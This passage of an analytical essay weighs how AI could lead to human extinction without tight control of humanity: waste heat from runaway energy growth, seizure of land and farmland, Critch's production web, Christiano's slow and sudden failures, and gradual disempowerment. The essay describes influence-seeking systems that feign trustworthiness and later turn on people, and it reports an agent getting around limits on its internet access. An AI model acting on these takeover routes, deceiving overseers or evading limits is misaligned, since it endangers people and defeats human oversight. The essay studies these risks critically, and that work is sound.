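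Warming of 7 °C would be a catastrophe, but people would probably survive near the poles and in the mountains. Extinction would take more heat, which exponential growth in energy use would quickly produce. As warming rose from 7 °C to 42 °C, people would have almost 70 years to retreat, bargain or fight if energy use grew by 3 per cent a year, but only about three years if it doubled annually.

Growth of 3 per cent a year is not far above the average of about 2 per cent since 1800. Annual doubling would be unprecedented, but some researchers think it possible once machines do all the work. *The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) argues that fully automated factories using present-day physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. In Forethought's July 2026 podcast episode *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, the physicist Damon Binder reaches a similar figure by estimating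 how fast the economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder commented that Binder's work makes such growth look possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

Robot production is now growing much more slowly. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* gives an average doubling time of about three years. It also finds that a shortage of one precision component limits humanoid robot output to roughly 500,000 a year, though supply should increase. If energy use doubled every three years, a 600-fold increase would take about 28 years.

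Known reserves of coal, oil and gas would last little more than a month at 12,000 terawatts, and ordinary solar panels covering all the land on Earth would produce less than 12,000 terawatts. An AI would therefore need nuclear power on an enormous scale, or sunlight collected in space and sent to Earth. If it relied on panels on the ground, people would lose their farmland, as in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, long before waste heat became dangerous. Such panels also add less heat than nuclear power or sunlight sent from space, since Earth would have absorbed most of the light they collect anyway.

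An AI might try to limit the heat because computers are harder to cool in hot surroundings. But many chips can run at 70 or 80 °C, so its machines might keep working on a planet far too hot for people. The AI could also overheat the planet with much less industry if it released greenhouse gases like those in RAND's scenario.

### Land, power and people who object

An agent could cause human extinction by changing the environment without needing anyone to obey it. A government that builds a dam has to move the villagers out of the valley because it wants them to live, but an agent that didn't care about them could fill the reservoir while they were still there. If it changed the whole planet with the same disregard, people could die even if they refused every order it gave.

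But the agent would need land, mines and power stations on a vast scale, and nearly all of these already belong to someone. It would have to buy them, receive them from governments or take them by force. It would also have to stop people from switching off the power, bombing the factories or building their own machines to fight it. Once human workers began to die, its machines would also have to maintain themselves.

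People would have plenty of warning if they tracked industrial construction rather than temperature. Suppose again that energy use doubled every year. Four years before waste heat reached a tenth of absorbed sunlight, energy use would already be almost 40 times today's, but the heat would have warmed the planet by less than half a degree. Nobody could overlook that much construction, but it would be difficult to persuade governments to stop it while it was still making people richer and the damage was still a forecast.

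The agent can overcome this resistance without tightly controlling humanity, because it only has to defend its sites and destroy the weapons that threaten them. It could let people everywhere else live as they liked until the heat or the loss of farmland reached them. This is close to the defenceless humanity that Cohen and Hutter describe. A self-sufficient AI facing a defenceless humanity could cause extinction without directing what most people did.

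Reaching that position might still be the hardest part. Several states have nuclear weapons, and billions of people would have strong reason to fight once they understood what was happening. Soares largely leaves this problem aside and Greenblatt assumes the AIs have already solved it, so neither shows that an AI could take and hold the land. An agent might avoid most of the fighting if people sold it the land and welcomed its factories, or if many competing firms built the factories with no single agent in charge.

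## Competition among AI systems with no one in charge

Competing firms and governments could build such a machine economy without any of them controlling humanity or wishing it harm. In the strongest version of this argument, every step makes sense to whoever takes it. A company that lets AI make its decisions works faster than its rivals, which then copy it or lose their customers. As machines take over the work, employers and governments need people less, so people lose the influence that came from being needed. The economy then takes over the land, water and energy that people live on, because nobody who still has power depends on those people. No one can stop the process by exposing a plot, because there isn't one, and a company that refuses to take part loses business to its competitors.

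Strictly speaking, human extinction through competition among AI systems would not refute the claim that an agent needs tight control to destroy humanity, because no agent would have destroyed it. But it would make the claim much less reassuring, since an AI that wanted people gone might only have to let the competition continue. This scenario is also not among the three cases Vermeer's team had studied when he wrote that extinction could not happen by accident.

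### Killing without wanting everyone dead

Critch and Tsimerman use a decision tree to sort scenarios into their five classes, first by whether the deaths were intentional and then by who intended them. A scenario that fits several classes goes into the first one it fits, so a massacre that a government planned and AI carried out would count as killing by the state.

Critch and Tsimerman argue that human extinction can count as intentional even if the killers did not mean to kill everyone. They borrow a legal rule under which someone who sets out to murder one person and kills a crowd has murdered the whole crowd. Their drone war therefore counts as intentional, although no government in it wants humanity to end. In their scenario about institutions, robotics companies fight their own governments until one company releases a disease, hoping to protect its staff and bargain for their safety.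 The bargaining fails and most people die. Only the scenarios about individuals and about AI involve anyone who sets out to kill everyone still alive.

An undirected process is therefore a broader category than an unintentional omnicide. In three of the five scenarios, nobody intends the final death toll. Those three could still happen if every agent that wanted to destroy humanity were removed, though the count doesn't show how likely any of the scenarios is.

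### From office software to empty fields

The unintentional scenario begins with changes that few people would think to oppose. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately offer no solutions, so the last column of this table is an addition to their account.

| Step | Why it looks reasonable | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Companies let AI handle their correspondence (2026) | AI is more patient, and customers come to prefer it | Keep staff who could take the work back |
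| Professionals and households buy humanoid robots (from 2027) | Robots save time, and people without one fall behind at work | Limit how many robots there are and what they may do |
| Some countries give robots legal rights (from about 2028) | Many people see robots as friends and their ownership as slavery | Protect robots from cruelty without letting them own land or vote |
| Politicians promise to follow AI advice, and some countries later elect AI systems | Economic results improve | Leave decisions to officials whom voters can remove |
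| Robots work, spend and vote as legal persons (from 2030) | They do better work and pledge their earnings to charity | Reserve land and political power for people |
| Landowners replace farms with solar panels | Panels earn more than crops | Ban the change, if people still have the power to do so |

People could easily reverse the first two steps. The decision to let robots own property and vote matters much more, because it makes humans a minority of both consumers and voters. A country could use any number of robots and still protect its farms, as long as only people could vote on the matter. Whether robots deserve these rights might be a hard moral question, however. Many of the robots in the scenario argue for their own rights because someone trained or asked them to, so it would be difficult to tell whether they were sentient.

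The dates are not believable. The story has robots making up about 2 per cent of the humanoid figures in big cities by 2027 or soon after, which means some 200,000 in a city of ten million people. Epoch AI estimates present production capacity at roughly 500,000 humanoid robots a year, which would supply only two or three such cities. A slower timetable would not change the logic of the story, but people could object through more elections.

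The ending is also more violent than the label "unintentional" suggests. When hungry people protest violently, machines kill them "as pests". Critch and Tsimerman write that most of the others starve within a few years after the world abandons agriculture. Even this scenario therefore leads to extinction only if something else kills the survivors.

### The production web

Critch told an earlier version of this story in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In it, AI first helps managers run their companies and then does most of the managers' work. Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities trade with one another faster and faster, until they form a "production web" that can operate without anyone outside it. Their human workers leave with generous retirement packages.

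Goods become so cheap and plentiful that nobody can make a legal case that the companies harm consumers. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they rely on the companies for basic needs, and the facilities are too well defended to shut down. The companies gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

Critch then retells the story with the steps rearranged. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or decline. In the fastest version, software organisations that trade in a digital currency start covering the Earth with factories early in their second year.

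Critch calls a process of this kind robust and *agent-agnostic*, meaning that it tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant, where the rest keep going if one person wanders off, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Competition keeps companies moving towards automation in a similar way. Critch therefore thinks that correcting or shutting down one AI system would not be enough, and that changing the whole group's destination might even be easier than holding back one member.

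Competition could have this effect even if no cautious company changed its mind. Suppose, with invented figures, that fully automated companies start with 1 per cent of the economy and grow by 30 per cent a year, while companies that keep people in charge grow by 3 per cent. The automated companies would make up half the economy after about 20 years. But the cautious companies would also have grown by 80 per cent, so their staff would have lost influence but kept their livelihoods. These people would be in danger only if both groups of companies needed something that neither could produce more of, such as land.

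Some of Critch's readers asked why companies would keep expanding production if their AI managers did what the owners wanted. An AI manager that foresaw disaster could warn the board, whose members would presumably want to survive. Critch answered that boards might tell their AI managers to stop consulting them, because the meetings made the company slower than its rivals. Every board might want all the companies to slow down, but none would want to go first. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks obedient AI would solve the whole problem. It is less convincing about the final stage of the disaster, because the boards would have to keep failing to agree while their own food ran out.

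### Christiano's slow and sudden failures

Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes two ways in which people could lose control of a world full of AI. In the gradual version, AI makes organizations much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. A company can measure its profits more easily than the good it does its customers, and police can count reported crimes more easily than they can prevent crime. Eventually companies raise profits mainly by manipulating customers and regulators, and police reduce complaints by suppressing them.

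People correct such problems for a while, until the systems become too complicated for anyone to understand. Many people are getting richer, so even well-informed observers disagree about whether anything has gone wrong. A few countries slow down and then fall behind economically and militarily.

The gradual version needs no coordination among AI systems. Millions of them pursue separate, simple goals, and together they obstruct large reforms, just as companies can each lobby against a law without conspiring. They don't have to want power either, though it is a misreading to think of them as simple tools, as a later discussion of the essay explains, *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*.

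In the sudden version, training produces some systems that seek influence. At first they behave well, because being useful is a good way to gain influence. Developers who reward systems that seem trustworthy may just get systems that are good at seeming trustworthy. Society eventually depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then sets off a series of failures, and the influence-seeking systems no longer have a reason to cooperate with people.

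These systems have to turn against people at about the same time, but they don't have to agree on it beforehand. Similarly, customers who fear that a bank will fail rush to withdraw their money without anyone organising them. Afterwards, the systems would have to keep people from regaining control and avoid destroying one another, which might take more cooperation than turning against people in the first place. The agents in the Hugging Face incident did organise themselves within hours, though most of them shared a developer and a task.

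| Account | What drives it | Coordination among AI systems | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production web | Competition to produce more and faster | Ordinary trade | People die out as vital resources disappear |
| Christiano's gradual failure | Goals that are easy to measure | None | People lose any real influence |
| Christiano's sudden failure | Systems that seek influence | Many turn at once, which a shared crisis could cause | Widespread destruction, after which people can't regain control |

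### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, offer the most detailed explanation of why markets and governments might stop serving people. They point out that people influence institutions in two ways. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people in order to function, so they have to look after them to some extent. The second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it disappear.

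In the United States, pay for labour is about 60 per cent of economic output, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. Companies grow, ship and sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. If AI did that work, much of the money would no longer go to them, and companies would have less reason to produce what people want.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives rulers a reason to educate them and make concessions. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI companies with today's oil states, which can often ignore their citizens because they don't need to tax them.

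Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that killed all its followers would normally disappear with them, which limits how harmful an ideology can be and still last. If AI systems could spread an ideology among themselves, it would no longer need human believers to survive.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence in one of these institutions can be used to corrupt another just as easily as to keep it in check, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both laws and public attitudes. Remedies can also move the problem from one institution to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can live without an employer, but they rely on a government that no longer needs them.

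The comparison with oil states supports only part of this argument. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, and several Gulf monarchies spend heavily on their citizens' housing and health care. Children do almost no paid work in rich countries, yet governments spend a great deal on them, partly because voters love their children. A government can more easily neglect people who are no longer economically useful, but that doesn't give it a reason to let them die.

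### Resistance and rollback

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for treating people as onlookers. He says these accounts include feedback that worsens disempowerment but omit feedback that would slow it. He notes that one related model explicitly assumes no outside disruption except limited resources. Yet people interpret what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and unions in the creative industries have gone on strike over AI. Many of the workers AI displaces will be highly skilled, so they may organise better than the machine-breakers did.

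Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt a smooth decline, but not to expect a safe outcome. He is probably right that people would revolt if they were losing their place in the economy. But he acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and he expects people who make their living from AI to defend it against those it has harmed. Kulveit and colleagues think that surveillance and automated police could stop protests before they threatened a government. If the conflict became violent, it could be the kind of crisis that sets off the sudden failure Christiano describes.

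He also doubts that every country would follow the same path, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and the Chinese Communist Party controls companies more tightly. If people in one country began to go hungry, others could learn from its mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries that gave up the economic benefits of AI would become weaker than those that didn't. A cautious country would then have to defend itself against more powerful neighbours. It could ban solar panels on its own farmland, but it could not keep out waste heat or replace oxygen lost from the air.

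Early harm may also teach people less than one would hope. Christiano argues that if people handle small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized failure that persuades them to act. By the time they did see one, they might be unable to reverse course. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers. People would then have nobody else to do the work, and the AI workers could stop them from taking it back.

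### From losing influence to dying

These accounts explain how people might lose influence much better than they explain how everyone would die. Christiano's gradual version does not end in death. Kulveit and colleagues write only that disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction, because people need substantial resources to flourish. A flowchart in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) runs from AI displacing workers to people being unable to afford what they need to survive. Sienicki and Sienicki outline a similar loss of authority, but theirs ends in permanent disempowerment.

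Critch is much more confident that people would die. In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he gives a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually hand over control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He thinks the handover will most likely happen between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the following decade. In the quoted passage, he lists pollution, resource depletion and armed conflict as possible causes but does not derive the 50 per cent from them.

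Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people remain prosperous while their share of the economy shrinks, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they can't meet their basic needs. A simple formula shows how one could turn into the other. Suppose that the economy grows *G*-fold, people's share of all income falls from 100 per cent to *h*, and food becomes *P* times as expensive. The amount of food people can afford, compared with today, is then:

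F = h × G / P

If the economy grows 100-fold and people's share falls to 2 per cent, they can buy twice as much food as now at today's prices. If competition for land makes food ten times as expensive, they can buy only a fifth as much as now. These figures are invented, but competition for land could plausibly raise food prices that much, because farming uses more than a third of the world's land. Christiano's estimate that sparing humanity would take a billionth of an AI's resources or less assumes that the AI can expand into space. Companies confined to Earth would give up a far larger share of their resources by leaving farmland alone.

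Famines have killed people in a similar way. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that people can starve even where there is enough food, if they have no means of getting it. About a million people died in the Irish famine of the 1840s while merchants went on exporting food, soldiers guarded some of the shipments, and landlords evicted tenants who could not pay their rent. Normally, a population can recover after a famine because each survivor has more land and food, but machines that kept buying up land could prevent this.

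Hungry people would also try to farm any land that was left, or take back what they had lost. To starve them all, somebody would have to keep them off every usable field. In a comment on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman warned that the essay's wording could make readers think its scenario involved no robot armies. He expected the AI systems to end up with military power that humanity could not overcome. This route may not require anyone to direct what most people do, but it does require force, even if thousands of separate owners each use it only to defend their own property.

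Human owners are a further obstacle to extinction. Someone who controlled a few automated farms could feed thousands of people, so some people would probably survive unless the owners also lost control of what they owned. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems might effectively own themselves. They also mention the English landed aristocracy, who started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats survived that loss, however. If human owners lost their farms for good, the result would be an AI takeover, even though no one had planned it.

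### Who has to cooperate

A plan to kill everyone might fail because some of its many helpers refuse. But under competition, a company that refuses to automate does not stop the others, so the people who want to stop the process have to act together. The earlier refusal formula now applies to them. If ten companies each have a 90 per cent chance of keeping to a slowdown, independently of one another, all ten will do so only about 35 per cent of the time. For 200 countries that each have a 99 per cent chance of complying, the figure is about 13 per cent.

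These figures are too pessimistic in some respects. A slowdown can still work if one participant far behind the leaders cheats, and only a few companies and countries can build the most advanced AI or the chips it needs. Decisions to comply can also depend on one another. A company that would lose by slowing down alone may be glad to slow down if it can check that its rivals have done so too.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of important decisions. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more companies gain by getting around it. They also write that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

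In 2026 the heads of some leading AI companies described their position in similar terms. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could do alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Semafor had reported in February that Anthropic was dropping its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

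This is fairly good evidence that the companies think slowing down alone would hurt them too much. It is weaker evidence of what they would do if offered a binding agreement, because companies can call for coordination without committing to anything, and rules can protect those already ahead. Not everyone wanted a slowdown. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had implied that the industry did not need one, and the Associated Press reported that President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

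Companies sometimes stop without waiting for their rivals. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent got around limits on its internet access. But OpenAI could see that its own system had misbehaved. In the production web, each company's AI may do roughly what the company asked, while the danger comes from what all the companies do together. A company that looked only at its own systems might find no reason to stop.
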